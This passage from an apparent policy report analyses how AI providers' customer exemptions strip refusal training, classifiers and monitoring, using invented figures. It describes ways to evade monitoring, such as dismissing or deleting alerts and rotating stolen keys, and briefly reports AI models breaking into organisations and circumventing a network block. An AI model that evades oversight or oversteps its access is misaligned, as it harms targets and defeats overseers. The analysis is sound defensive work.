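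Anthropic reports that, apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities), none of the misuse it describes involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. This has some value as evidence because Anthropic had logs in which misuse could have shown up for most of the summer. It required 30 days' retention for those models from 9 June and didn't announce temporary ZDR for eligible Fable customers until September. The finding doesn't cover anything those customers have done since. It also leaves out the Discord group, presumably because Anthropic doesn't count unauthorised access without an attack as misuse of this kind.

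A made-up example shows how much the logs matter. Suppose a provider has a 50% chance of discovering any one serious incident on an ordinary account, and a 5% chance on an account with ZDR and lifted filters. If ten incidents occurred on ordinary accounts, the provider would have about a 0.1% chance (0.5¹⁰) of discovering none of them. For ten incidents on exempted accounts, that chance would be about 60% (0.95¹⁰). It would fall below 5% only if there were at least 59 incidents on the exempted accounts.

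## How much protection is lost when one status removes several layers?

A thief with Calder's key, a dishonest applicant and an employee with a grudge all benefit when the provider has removed safeguards from the account they use. How much they benefit depends on how many attacks those safeguards would have stopped. No provider has published enough data to calculate this, so the calculation below uses invented figures. They show how the loss of protection depends on each input, and aren't estimates of how much misuse occurs.

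### A calculation with invented figures

Suppose an attack gets past refusal training 20% of the time, past the classifiers 5% of the time and past monitoring 30% of the time. Getting past monitoring means that the provider doesn't detect the attack in time to stop it. If the layers fail independently, the share of attacks that get past all three is

0.20 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.003, or 0.3%.

Now suppose that 1% of attackers hold a privileged status that removes all three layers. Of 100,000 attacks, 99,000 come through ordinary accounts, and 297 of those succeed. The other 1,000 all succeed. That makes 1,297 successes, or about 1.3%, which is 4.3 times the original rate.

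In general, if *s* is the share of attackers with the status and *q* is their success rate, then

overall success rate = (1 − s) × 0.003 + s × q,

where *q* is the product of the miss rates of the layers still in force. The table keeps *s* at 1% and removes each possible combination of layers.

| Layers removed | Success rate with the status | Overall success rate | Multiple of the original rate |
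|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.30% | 1 |
| Monitoring | 1% | 0.31% | 1.02 |
| Refusal training | 1.5% | 0.31% | 1.04 |
| Refusal training and monitoring | 5% | 0.35% | 1.16 |
| Classifiers | 6% | 0.36% | 1.19 |
| Classifiers and monitoring | 20% | 0.50% | 1.66 |
| Refusal training and classifiers | 30% | 0.60% | 1.99 |
| All three | 100% | 1.30% | 4.32 |

The 100% is an upper limit because the AI model may not be able to do what the attacker wants. This happened in about a third of Anthropic's Red Team benchmark attempts.

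When the status removes all three layers, the 1% of attackers who hold it account for 77% of the successful attacks. Attackers with and without the status produce equal numbers of successes when s, the share who hold it, satisfies s = 0.003 × (1 − s), which gives about 0.3%. This break-even share is about 1% if the status removes only refusal training and classifiers, and about 4.8% if it removes only classifiers.

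Better safeguards on ordinary accounts lower these thresholds. If the provider halved the classifiers' miss rate, ordinary accounts would produce about 149 successes instead of 297, but exempt accounts would still produce 1,000. The overall rate would fall only from 1.30% to 1.15%.

### Why the number of layers is a rough guide

Removing a layer multiplies an attacker's chance of success by one divided by that layer's miss rate. With these figures, removing the classifiers multiplies it by 20, removing refusal training by 5 and removing monitoring by 3.3. Removing both refusal training and monitoring multiplies it by about 17. A status that removes only the classifiers therefore lets 6% of attacks succeed, while one that removes the other two layers lets 5% succeed. Counting the layers an exemption removes is an unreliable way to limit exemptions, because two weak layers can matter less than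 one strong one.

The comparison is close, though. Removing the classifiers lets through more attacks than removing the other two layers only if the classifiers miss less than 6% of attacks, the other layers' joint miss rate (0.20 × 0.30). Replacing the 20% with Astra's 8.5% miss rate on OpenAI's jailbreaks reverses the order, because removing the classifiers alone then lets through about 2.6% of attacks, while removing the other two layers still lets through 5%. Without the miss rates, nobody can tell whether counting the layers each exemption removes ranks the exemptions correctly.

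It can also be unclear what counts as one layer. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) notes that there is no agreement on how many layers a defence should have. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a production system in which a probe scores each exchange and a second, separate classifier checks only those that score above a threshold. Although the two classifiers might look like two layers, the second can correct the probe's false alarms but can't catch the attacks that the probe misses.

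### Vetting and the beta-factor method

Vetting determines how many attackers obtain a status. Suppose a provider reviews applicants separately for each of the three exemptions, and each review wrongly approves 1% of the attackers who apply. If the reviews fail independently, one attacker in a million gets all three exemptions (0.01³). But the failures may not be independent, because one set of forged company documents could deceive all three reviewers.

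Reliability engineers have a standard way of handling this. It is called the beta-factor method, and ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method*, from a maker of reliability software, describes how it divides a component's failures into two parts. A share β comes from a cause that the components have in common, and the remaining share, 1 − β, comes from the component's own faults. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* adds the main simplification, which is that when the common cause occurs, every component in the group fails. If each review fails with probability *q*, the probability that all three fail is approximately

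βq + ((1 − β)q)³.

With *q* at 1% and half the failures sharing a cause, this is 0.005 + 0.005³, or about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the figure for independent reviews. PTC's version of the method leaves out the second term but gives practically the same answer because that term is so small.

Under these assumptions, extra reviews soon add little protection. A second review cuts the failure rate from 1% to about 0.5%, and a third cuts it by less than 0.003 percentage points. Shared causes of failure make an even larger difference when there are more components. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which ten safety techniques each fail one time in ten. If they are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If only a tenth of each technique's failures share a cause, the beta-factor method gives about one in a hundred.

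The next table adds vetting to the calculation. It assumes that every attacker applies for all three exemptions and that nobody obtains a status in any other way.

| How the provider decides | Attackers with all three exemptions | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One review grants all three | 1% | 1.30% |
| Three independent reviews | 0.0001% | 0.38% |
| Three reviews, half of failures sharing a cause | 0.5% | 0.84% |

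When reviews are independent, the rate stays slightly above 0.3%, mainly because some attackers deceive one reviewer and get one exemption. When the reviews' errors share causes, separate reviews still help, but they reduce the rate only about half as much as independent ones would.

The value of β is a guess, because AI providers don't publish records of bad approvals from which to estimate it. Nuclear engineers can estimate such factors from records of equipment failures, and their industry published its first guideline on common-mode failures in 1975, according to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. Where the same account team handles every request from a customer, β could be well above one half. If a thief steals the customer's key, β is effectively 1, because that key carries every exemption the account has, however many reviewers approved them.

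### Real layers overlap

The 0.3% baseline assumes that the three layers fail independently. Nuclear engineers treat independence between layers as something they must design for, and people who have tested for it in software have mostly not found it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Knight and Leveson examined programs that different people had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training made similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. The paper also describes a study in which Nogueira and colleagues found this pattern in code from twelve AI models across 224 problems. Voting among five implementations produced less than half of the reliability gain expected from independent failures.

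The closest evidence on safeguards comes from Yang's *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), which studied gates that check an AI agent's actions before they run. One gate was a set of 174 text patterns, and four others were language models acting as judges. On 560 actions that the gates should have blocked, two of the judges each missed 10.5%. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The pattern gate missed 13.4% on its own, and 1.3% of the actions got past both it and one of these judges, close to the rate expected from independent errors.

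Yang converts these results into the number of independent layers that would give the same protection:

n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g),

where *g* is the geometric mean of the gates' individual miss rates. For the two judges, this is ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers. Across the different pairs, two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers when Yang counted a referral to a human as a miss, and a judge plus the pattern gate was worth 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together were worth about 1.65, which is less than two independent gates.

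A gate's miss rate was also a poor guide to how much protection is lost by removing it. Extra patterns for cloud systems cut the pattern gate's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. The most reliable way for a provider to measure the protection lost to an exemption is therefore to send the same attacks through all its safeguards with and without the exemption.

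Yang's test did not include an attacker who adapted to the gates, and an attacker who knew the patterns could write an action that matched none of them. The pattern gate missed 53% of one set of cases outside the patterns' usual subjects. Yang also notes that finding no correlation between the pattern gate and the judges doesn't prove they are independent, and the formal test for independence failed.

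Refusal training and a classifier built from a language model are probably more like two judges than a judge and a list of patterns. If every attack that got past the classifiers also got past refusal training, 5% would get past both layers, compared with 1% if the layers were independent. The midpoint, 3%, is a reasonable guess because Yang's pairs of judges had a median correlation about half as high as their miss rates allowed. It corresponds to a correlation of about 0.23 in the formula that Alotaibi and Ahmed use. If monitoring is still independent, the baseline rises from 0.3% to 0.9%.

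A higher baseline makes the exemption look less harmful in relative terms because the overlapping layers were providing less protection in the first place. If 1% of attackers have all three layers removed, the overall success rate is about 1.9%, which is 2.1 times the baseline instead of 4.3 times. In absolute terms, the exemption still adds about one percentage point. Alotaibi and Ahmed couldn't show that their own seven safeguards were independent, and found that combining the results for single layers understated what got past all seven together.

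If turning off the classifiers also removes the signals that monitoring relies on, 20% of attacks succeed under a classifier exemption instead of 6%. An exemption from human review can have a similar effect. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human. Its miss rate was 1.4% if someone handled those referrals and 9.8% if nobody did. Microsoft's modified monitoring has no employee to handle such referrals.

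### Attackers choose their route, and detection comes late

The calculation fixes the share of attackers with a status at 1%, but real attackers choose the route where they expect to succeed. With all three layers removed, each extra percentage point of attackers with a status raises the overall success rate by about one percentage point, and a 5% share gives an overall rate of 5.3%. How fast the share would grow depends on how hard it is to obtain a status by theft, deception or employment, which the calculation does not model.

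Persistence can narrow the gap between ordinary and exempt accounts, because an attacker on an ordinary account can try again. If each try had an independent 0.3% chance of success, at least one of 100 tries would succeed about 26% of the time, and the exempt account's advantage would be mostly speed. But the tries wouldn't be independent in practice, and a provider that keeps logs could close the account long before the hundredth.

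The 30% figure for monitoring also rests on the assumption that detecting an attack is the same as stopping it. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured the two separately. They built about 6,200 simulated transcripts of AI agents at work and marked a "harm window" in the harmful ones, from the agent's first commitment to something harmful until the action that completes the attack. A monitor gets credit only if its first warning falls inside the window.

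On attacks that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, the monitors that judged the agent's actions distinguished harmful transcripts from harmless ones well, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But all 17 monitor configurations did poorly at placing their first warning inside the window. Some of those warnings may have come too early, and a provider might welcome an early warning. Still, these monitors read each transcript step by step, whereas retrospective monitoring may not start until the conversation is over.

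Suppose that monitoring detects 70% of attacks, as before, but half of those detections come too late. Monitoring then stops only 35% of attacks, so an attacker who faces neither refusals nor classifiers succeeds 65% of the time instead of 30%. This weakens the argument that filters can be lifted because monitoring continues.

The calculation also undervalues monitoring because it treats each attack as a separate event. After a late detection, the provider can still close the account, warn the victim and train its classifiers on the attack, which protects against the next one. The multiple of 1.02 for removing monitoring alone omits these benefits, so it is almost certainly too low.

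### Which inputs has anyone measured?

The table lists the inputs with the nearest published measurement of each.

| Input | Figure used | Nearest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that get past refusal training | 20% | OpenAI: 8.5% for Astra and 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Attacks that get past classifiers | 5% | Anthropic: 0 of 50 attempts on its cyber benchmark |
| Attacks that get past monitoring | 30% | Pramod and colleagues: simulated transcripts only |
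| Overlap between layers | None, then halfway | Yang, and Alotaibi and Ahmed, on other systems |
| Attackers with a privileged status | 1% | None |
| Attackers wrongly approved by a review | 1% | None |
| Review failures that share a cause | Half | None |

The refusal figures come from a set of jailbreaks that OpenAI chose, so they may not match what real attackers send. Fifty attempts are too few to rule out a classifier miss rate of up to about 6%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports larger-scale results, but they measure different things. Its production system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, which measures inconvenience. Testers also found high-risk vulnerabilities in it at a lower rate than in an earlier design (0.00505 against 0.00885). That rate isn't the share of attacks that get through, because a jailbreak that works once may work repeatedly for whoever has it.

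*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by measuring how long it takes to defeat the safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below some limit. In the paper's hypothetical example, a red team (people the developer pays to get round its safeguards) tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each success takes. The developer tests account bans separately, by having a second team measure how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. In the main test, the developer tells the red team when a ban would have happened and adds the second team's time.

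The result feeds into a model of how long an attacker would need in total. If an attacker sends *Q* requests a day to an AI model without safeguards, then *r* requests take r/Q days. Safeguards add E(r) days of evasion, and Clymer and colleagues assume that the chance of causing harm is the same once the attacker has spent the extra time:

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q).

In this model, safeguards work by making some attackers give up before they finish. The red team measures E(r), but experts have to estimate the number of attackers, how long each would persist and how much damage a successful attack would cause. Clymer and colleagues call the model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

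Their argument covers a beginner with less than $30,000, who has to defeat the safeguards from outside. Two of its claims fail for an exempt customer. The first is that the safeguards tested are no stronger than those in use, which is false if the red team tests an ordinary account and the attacker has Calder's. The second is that the safeguards will stay in place. Part of the evidence for this is that nobody outside the developer is likely to be able to remove them, but with an exemption the developer removes them itself.

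A provider could repeat the test from an account with Calder's settings. For an account with all three exemptions, E(r) would be close to zero, and the chance of causing harm would be about the same as with no safeguards. Testing accounts with one or two exemptions would be more useful, because the red team's times would show how much protection the remaining layers add.

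## Can another control replace the layer that was removed?

An account with all three exemptions has almost nothing left to slow an attacker unless the provider adds a compensating control, a safeguard that makes up for one it removed. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI put most of their effort into replacing monitoring, because customers were contesting that layer.

### The retention dispute

On 9 June, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for its Mythos-class models, overriding customers' existing zero data retention terms. Anthropic had warned in a report, quoted by Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, that the policy would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't do the same.

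OpenAI kept offering ZDR to eligible customers, while companies in finance, healthcare and law found they couldn't adopt Anthropic's new models. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributes this to privacy rules, including the EU's data protection law. There were also practical objections. A bank that lets another company hold its data has to notify its own customers and amend contracts, and Anthropic heard from firms whose rules don't allow outside reviewers, however careful, to read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports.

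On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to keep offering ZDR. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and gave eligible customers ZDR on its Fable models until EFS was ready.

The two companies agree that software has to compare requests with one another to catch some attacks. They disagreed about who holds the text during the comparison and who reads what the software flags.

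Anthropic removed the old control before its replacement was available. It announced the interim ZDR on 1 September and opened a public beta of EFS on 23 November, so for nearly twelve weeks an eligible Fable customer could have neither stored logs nor a substitute for them. Customers who haven't joined the beta may still have neither. On Amazon Bedrock, the interim arrangement ends on 31 December, after which AWS will keep all Fable traffic for up to 30 days. OpenAI's ZDR customers had never had monitoring across requests, so they lost nothing in the same period.

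### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

The EFS beta keeps the 30-day log but moves it into the customer's own cloud account and takes Anthropic's staff out of the review.

1. The customer sends a request, and refusal training and the real-time classifiers apply as usual.
2. Anthropic's systems write an encrypted safety record to storage that the customer supplies. According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the record can include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning. The customer holds the encryption keys, sets the access policies and keeps the audit logs.
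3. Anthropic's software, which the cloud service runs, makes occasional 15-minute scans of the stored records. It looks across a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for stolen credentials.
4. If it finds something, it creates a "Safety Case". This gives a category of harm, a status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, but not their text.
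5. The customer's security team reviews the case and reports back to Anthropic.

Anthropic's September announcement mentioned only flags that go to the customer. Jon Turow, who leads safeguards for the company's most advanced models, later told Metz that Anthropic will also receive an alert but won't be able to open the related data. In *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi describes what Anthropic receives as monitoring metadata.

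It is unclear how reviewers would read the flagged conversations. The records are stored in the customer's account, but in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly, and the Safety Case leaves out the text. Reviewers may have to match the identifiers against conversation logs that the customer keeps elsewhere, or Anthropic may provide a tool for opening flagged records. If reviewers need separate logs, a company that keeps none would receive warnings it can't investigate.

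By late November the EFS beta covered the Claude Platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. EFS could help with the odd situation on Bedrock, where Anthropic's cyber programme has admitted only customers who are exempt from retention. The programme's terms, dated 6 October, describe EFS as forthcoming. On the Claude Platform, EFS covers requests through the main Messages API. It doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, batch results or sessions of Anthropic's hosted agents, all of which need storage to work.

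### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI also leaves customer content on infrastructure that the customer controls, but it keeps the power to act. In August it was developing a version that stores the content on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems examine related interactions together for patterns such as repeated probing of the safeguards, coordination between accounts, or an agent that carries on after someone tells it to stop.

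When these systems find a risk, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to enforce its policies against the account. Its staff never see the content, even when the software has flagged it. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can investigate using its own records and share some of them in an appeal.

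The rollout began in September, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report. No source shows how many customers have the system. OpenAI also promised a technical white paper for September, but there is no sign that it has appeared. Among other things, the paper would need to explain how OpenAI's software can read content that OpenAI's staff can't decrypt.

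Confidential computing, which processes data inside isolated hardware whose security outsiders can verify, may partly replace the removed layer. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI began testing this for the model itself in November, in a pilot where a small group of customers' prompts and answers stay encrypted while the model processes them. Classifiers would presumably have to run inside the same isolated hardware to read the data, but no source describes how OpenAI handles this.

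The table compares the two systems with the arrangements they are meant to improve on.

| Arrangement | Where the text is kept | Who holds the keys | What the provider's staff can see | Who can act on a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | With Anthropic, on its own platform | Anthropic, unless the customer opts to | Flagged text, through approved reviewers | Anthropic |
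| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Customer's cloud account | Customer | An alert and metadata | Customer; Anthropic's role isn't clear |
| Private Safety Processing | Customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's in encrypted form | Customer | Category and severity | OpenAI and the customer |
| ZDR without either system | Nowhere, apart from exceptions | Not applicable | Classifier results on single exchanges | Provider |

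### A thief, an employee and a dishonest customer

Anthropic intends EFS to satisfy the retention requirement of its cyber programme once the system is generally available. A bank's red team could then work with very few cyber filters while its logs stay in the bank's own cloud. How well this works as a substitute depends on who is misusing the account.

Customer-side review may be better than the provider's own against a thief. The bank wants the thief out as much as Anthropic does. It also knows things Anthropic can't, such as whether the employee whose key is in use is on holiday, and it can cancel the key at once. Under OpenAI's design, OpenAI can also suspend the account without waiting for someone at the bank to read the alert.

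But under EFS the customer has to provide the staff to read the alerts, as Help Net Security pointed out in September. Unlike a large bank, a twelve-person testing firm like Calder probably has nobody on duty at night. The thief also has until the next scan to act, and Metz doesn't report the time between scans. An intruder who has got into the customer's cloud account, and not merely copied a key, might be able to delete the safety records or hide the warnings, but couldn't reach a log that Anthropic held.

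When an employee is malicious, the employer knows something the provider doesn't: who its clients are. If Calder's tester uses the model against a hospital that isn't a client, Calder can check the hospital against its client list, provided that someone other than the tester does it.

The software still has to send an alert, though. Questions about exploits are normal traffic for Calder. If the monitoring treats them as suspicious, Calder's reviewers will get warnings about honest work every day and may stop reading the warnings. If it allows for Calder's profession, it may miss the tester too. OpenAI's signal has a similar limitation, because an authorised penetration test and a break-in both fit a category of "cyber" and a high severity.

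Neither system does well against a dishonest customer organisation. One customer whom Anthropic quotes in support of EFS welcomes "control of what's done after something that might exceed a safeguard is detected". The same control would let a spyware company receive the flag, mark the case as authorised work and tell Anthropic so. Anthropic would have an alert, some metadata and the customer's word. A long series of dismissed cyber alerts might look suspicious from a retailer, but a busy, honest red team would produce the same series.

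The customer also owns the storage and the keys. Because its staff can't read the safety records, it would struggle to pick out the incriminating ones, but it could delete everything or withdraw the key. The problem would be small if the model stopped answering whenever it couldn't write a record, and large otherwise, but no source shows whether it stops.

OpenAI's design is stronger here because OpenAI receives the signal however the customer interprets it. OpenAI can restrict the account, and the customer then has to share content if it wants the decision reversed. This puts the burden of proof on the customer, which has the evidence. But both systems show a dishonest customer which activity triggered a warning, and this helps it avoid another.

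Some invented figures show how much the person who receives the alert matters. Let *d* be the chance that the software raises a flag in time and *a* the chance that whoever receives it acts against the sender. The attacker gets past monitoring with probability

1 − d × a.

The calculation in the previous section used 30%, which corresponds to *d* = 70% and a recipient who always acts. Suppose the software is just as good under EFS, and the customer acts on 90% of alerts about thieves, 60% of alerts about its own employees and none of the alerts about itself. The probability of getting past this layer becomes 37% for thieves, 58% for employees and 100% for the customer. If OpenAI acted on its own signal against a dishonest organisation 30% of the time, that organisation would get past 79% of the time. On an account with no refusals or filters, these are also the overall success rates. Even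 if the numbers are wrong, it seems right that EFS nearly restores the missing layer when the customer is the victim, and restores none of it when the customer is the attacker, unless Anthropic acts on its alert alone.

### What even an honest customer's log can't give the provider

Ordinary retention lets a provider compare customers. Anthropic justified storing data by saying that software had to correlate it "across time and accounts", and OpenAI lists coordination between accounts among the risks. If each customer's text stays in that customer's storage, the provider can compare companies only through alerts and metadata. An attacker who rotates through keys stolen from several firms, doing a little with each, could stay below the alert threshold at every firm.

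Providers also learn from the data they store, but according to Exame, Anthropic doesn't use EFS data to train models or classifiers. That assurance is important for a law firm, but it means that an attack the monitoring catches at one customer won't directly improve the filters that protect other customers. A careful customer could volunteer the transcript, as OpenAI's appeals process allows.

The provider can't review old traffic by hand either. Anthropic reviewed stored test runs months later and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Under EFS, its software could in principle re-examine the last 30 days of traffic with a better detector, but its investigators couldn't read any of it.

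In September, Anthropic described customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review as three separate options. A red team could therefore keep its workspace's logs in its own storage while Anthropic's reviewers retained some right to see flagged material, though many of the customers who asked for EFS would refuse that.

### Controls on who gets in

The cyber programmes also compensate for removed safeguards by limiting who can reach an exempted account. Anthropic requires more security measures from customers as it loosens the filters. Defense Access requires two-factor login and API keys that last no more than seven days. From 15 December 2026 it also requires phishing-resistant login, such as a hardware security key that won't work on a fake site, and no longer allows long-lived keys. Red Team Access adds company-owned devices, control over outbound network traffic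 and background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection.

Under the seven-day limit, a thief who copies a key at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average, whereas the ShinyHunters attackers used one victim's key for about three weeks. But a thief who still has access to the system that holds the keys can copy the next one. Anthropic recommends replacing keys with Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity to the cloud platform and gets a temporary credential, so there is no lasting secret to leak. In Anthropic's console, Red Team and Specialized workspaces must already have API keys turned off.

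Anthropic's *Claude enterprise solutions* lists address allowlisting among its controls for companies. Allowlisting makes an account usable only from the customer's own network addresses, so a stolen key would be useless to someone outside that network. It does not stop an intruder who works from one of the customer's own computers.

Other conditions limit Red Team Access to 75 users and Specialized Access to 25. In the console, every administrator counts towards the limit, and an organisation that exceeds it loses access to the programme in all its workspaces until it is back under the limit. If each user had a one in a thousand chance of misusing the model in a given year (again an invented figure), the chance of at least one case that year would be about 7% with 75 users and 2.5% with 25.

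Anthropic enforces some of these rules in software and relies on customers' statements for others. The console keeps a workspace inactive until it meets the requirements on keys and seats, but the applicant attests to its own background checks and device security. An organisation could attest falsely, through dishonesty or carelessness.

Some controls restrict where an exemption applies. Anthropic's programme works only in the workspaces an administrator assigns, and never in the default one. OpenAI leaves Daybreak's reduced refusals off until a request turns them on. The ban on outside users keeps them from prompting a model with reduced safeguards through a product. These rules are the most direct way to preserve a layer because they keep refusal training and classifiers in force for everyone who doesn't need the exemption, but they don't stop misuse by someone with access to an exempt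 workspace.

One scoping rule protects monitoring directly. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains that turning off retention in a workspace removes any programme there that requires it. A customer that has loosened filters on that condition therefore can't drop the log later and keep the looser filters. Under this rule, Calder's third step, the request for ZDR, would have cancelled its second. The rule places very little burden on customers, and the software applies it automatically.

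The table sets out which layer, if any, each control can stand in for.

| Control | Whom it mainly stops | Layer it can stand in for | Shows the provider what a user did? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | Thieves with a password | None | No |
| Short-lived keys, or none | Thieves with a copied key | None | No |
| Address allowlisting | Thieves outside the customer's network | None | No |
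| Seat limits and background checks | Some malicious employees | None | No |
| Internal use only | Outsiders using a customer's product | None, but confines the exemption | No |
| Separate workspace, or exemption off by default | Users who don't need the exemption | Keeps refusal training and classifiers for all other traffic | No |
| Outbound network controls | Agents and users reaching forbidden systems | Classifiers, in part | No, but the customer may have a record |
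| Programme ends if retention does | Customers who would drop the log | Keeps monitoring in place | Yes |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Thieves and some employees | Monitoring, in part | Alerts only |
| Private Safety Processing | Thieves, some employees and, to a lesser extent, dishonest customers | Monitoring, in part | Category and severity |

Unlike the other access controls, outbound network controls act after the model has answered. They block the connection an attack would use, rather than its text as a classifier does. They are also the only item on Anthropic's list that would do much about an agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI's models got around a network block of this kind before they reached Hugging Face, so the control is not complete protection.

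In theory, access controls can reduce misuse as much as a layer does. In the earlier calculation, 1% of attackers held a status that removed all three layers, and 1.30% of all attacks succeeded. Restoring a monitor that stops 70% of these privileged attackers would lower that rate to 0.60%. To achieve the same reduction, login rules, short-lived keys and background checks would have to keep out about 70% of them. This may be realistic for attackers using stolen keys, but not for a dishonest organisation, which is entitled to its login.

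Monitoring and login checks also differ in what the provider learns, even if their numbers are equal. With monitoring, a provider that misses an attacker today may notice them next week. If a login check passes the wrong person, it gives no second chance to catch them, because every later request arrives under a valid identity. Controls like login checks are therefore a good addition to logging but not a good reason to go without it.

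### Has anyone outside the companies tested them?

None of the announcements or press reports cites an independent test of how much misuse either system catches, and neither provider has published detection results. Abdullahi names Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe as companies that evaluated EFS in private testing, and OpenAI tried its system with early customers. These testers were well placed to judge whether the storage and keys fitted their own rules, but they had less reason to check whether the system would catch their own misuse.

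Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and verifiable hardware can give stronger guarantees than policy alone. The talk also lists trust boundaries, appeals, incidents and software updates among the open challenges. Updates are difficult because a customer that has verified a piece of monitoring software has to verify it again whenever the provider changes it, while the provider wants to change it as soon as someone finds a new jailbreak.

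A useful test wouldn't be hard to design. Pramod and colleagues have already built simulated transcripts of agents at work, and a provider could run them through an ordinary account and an EFS account and compare the alerts. The testers would also have to play the customer, once as an attentive security team and once as a company that dismisses every alert. The run with dismissed alerts would show whether Anthropic ever acts when the customer reports that nothing is wrong.

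## Should one status be allowed to remove more than one layer?

Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI has shown how well the two companies' substitutes for monitoring work, but providers still have to decide whether one customer may hold several exemptions. The simplest policy is to let no single status remove more than one layer.

### The rule and three alternatives

Taken literally, the rule would not have stopped Calder, which had three statuses that each removed one layer. A useful version has to count what applies to each request:

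*For any one request, exemptions may weaken or switch off at most one of the three layers, whichever statuses the exemptions come from.*

Under this one-layer rule, a bank could have zero data retention (ZDR) for its lawyers and looser cyber filters for its red team, but not both for the same request. Anthropic's July 2026 arrangement worked much like this. The rule also has to count indirect effects, because turning off a classifier weakens two layers if it also deprives the monitoring system of signals.

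The provider also needs a fixed baseline for counting the layers a status removes. If the baseline were the ordinary account, the provider could meet a limit on removals by weakening that account, since a filter that is off for everyone needs no exemption. Google's configurable filters are already off by default on newer Gemini models. The count should therefore start from the protections the provider considers necessary in a given field.

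There are three main alternatives. A replacement rule would let a customer hold any number of exemptions, provided that the provider replaced each missing layer with a control that stops about as much misuse. A separate-decisions rule would also allow any number, but different people would have to approve each one, using different evidence. A scoping rule would limit each exemption to the field, workspace and period that the customer's reason covers.

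Each alternative leaves a different gap. The replacement rule depends on measurements that providers haven't published. Deciding on each exemption separately makes it harder for a dishonest applicant to get them all, but it doesn't limit a thief, whose stolen key carries every exemption on the account. Scoping reduces the number of requests that lack protection, but the requests inside the scope may have no protection.

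### The case for a hard limit

A provider can approve the wrong customer, or approve the right one and later have that customer's key stolen. Under the one-layer rule, either event removes only one layer. With the invented figures used earlier, a thief who steals an account exempt only from classifiers succeeds 6% of the time, compared with 100% if the account has all three exemptions.

Anthropic's reasoning about trusted customers relies on a layer of safeguards staying in place. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) considers seven ways an attacker might get sustained help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In one, the attacker is approved as a trusted customer or steals such a customer's key. Anthropic judged this unlikely because it vets these customers, sets security requirements for them, looks for leaked keys and keeps monitoring how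 they use the model.

Only the monitoring would reveal what an exempted account was being used for. Vetting and security requirements mostly apply before the first harmful request, and a search for leaked keys finds only keys that somebody publishes or offers for sale. Anthropic also expected such an attacker to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, a pattern that stored traffic helps to reveal. If the same customer also had ZDR, Anthropic's argument would be much weaker.

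The one-layer rule is also easy to enforce, because nobody has to estimate how well each layer works. Software can count a workspace's exemptions before turning on another. Anthropic's console already does something similar when it ends a programme that requires retention as soon as the customer turns retention off. The other rules need more judgement, possibly from people who have sales targets to meet.

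This simple rule treats all layers as equal, but under some plausible figures, losing the classifiers alone does more damage than losing the other two layers together.

### Objections and replies

**A customer that is trustworthy in one respect may be trustworthy in others.** When a provider checks a bank's identity, security and record, it learns something relevant to every exemption the bank might want. Refusing a second exemption after granting the first seems to ignore that evidence.

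But the evidence is about the bank, and the person sending the requests may be a thief or a resentful employee. Customers also often get the second exemption because they need it. A bank qualifies for ZDR because it has confidential data, which is no evidence that it will use a hacking model well. The objection is strongest where very few attackers could ever reach the account, as may be true of Anthropic's Specialized Access, which has at most 25 users and involves the US government in the review. Outsiders can't judge this unless providers publish how often they approve the wrong customers.

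Ordinary work in security or biology, such as a penetration tester's questions, can trigger all three layers, and so can a crisis service's notes. A customer exempt from only one layer could therefore still be unable to work.

Unlike refusals and filters, monitoring doesn't normally interrupt the customer's work, though the customer gives up some privacy and occasionally has to talk with the provider. One exemption may be enough to get past both refusals and filters. Anthropic's Red Team testers succeeded about as often as a model with no safeguards, although refusal training apparently remained in force.

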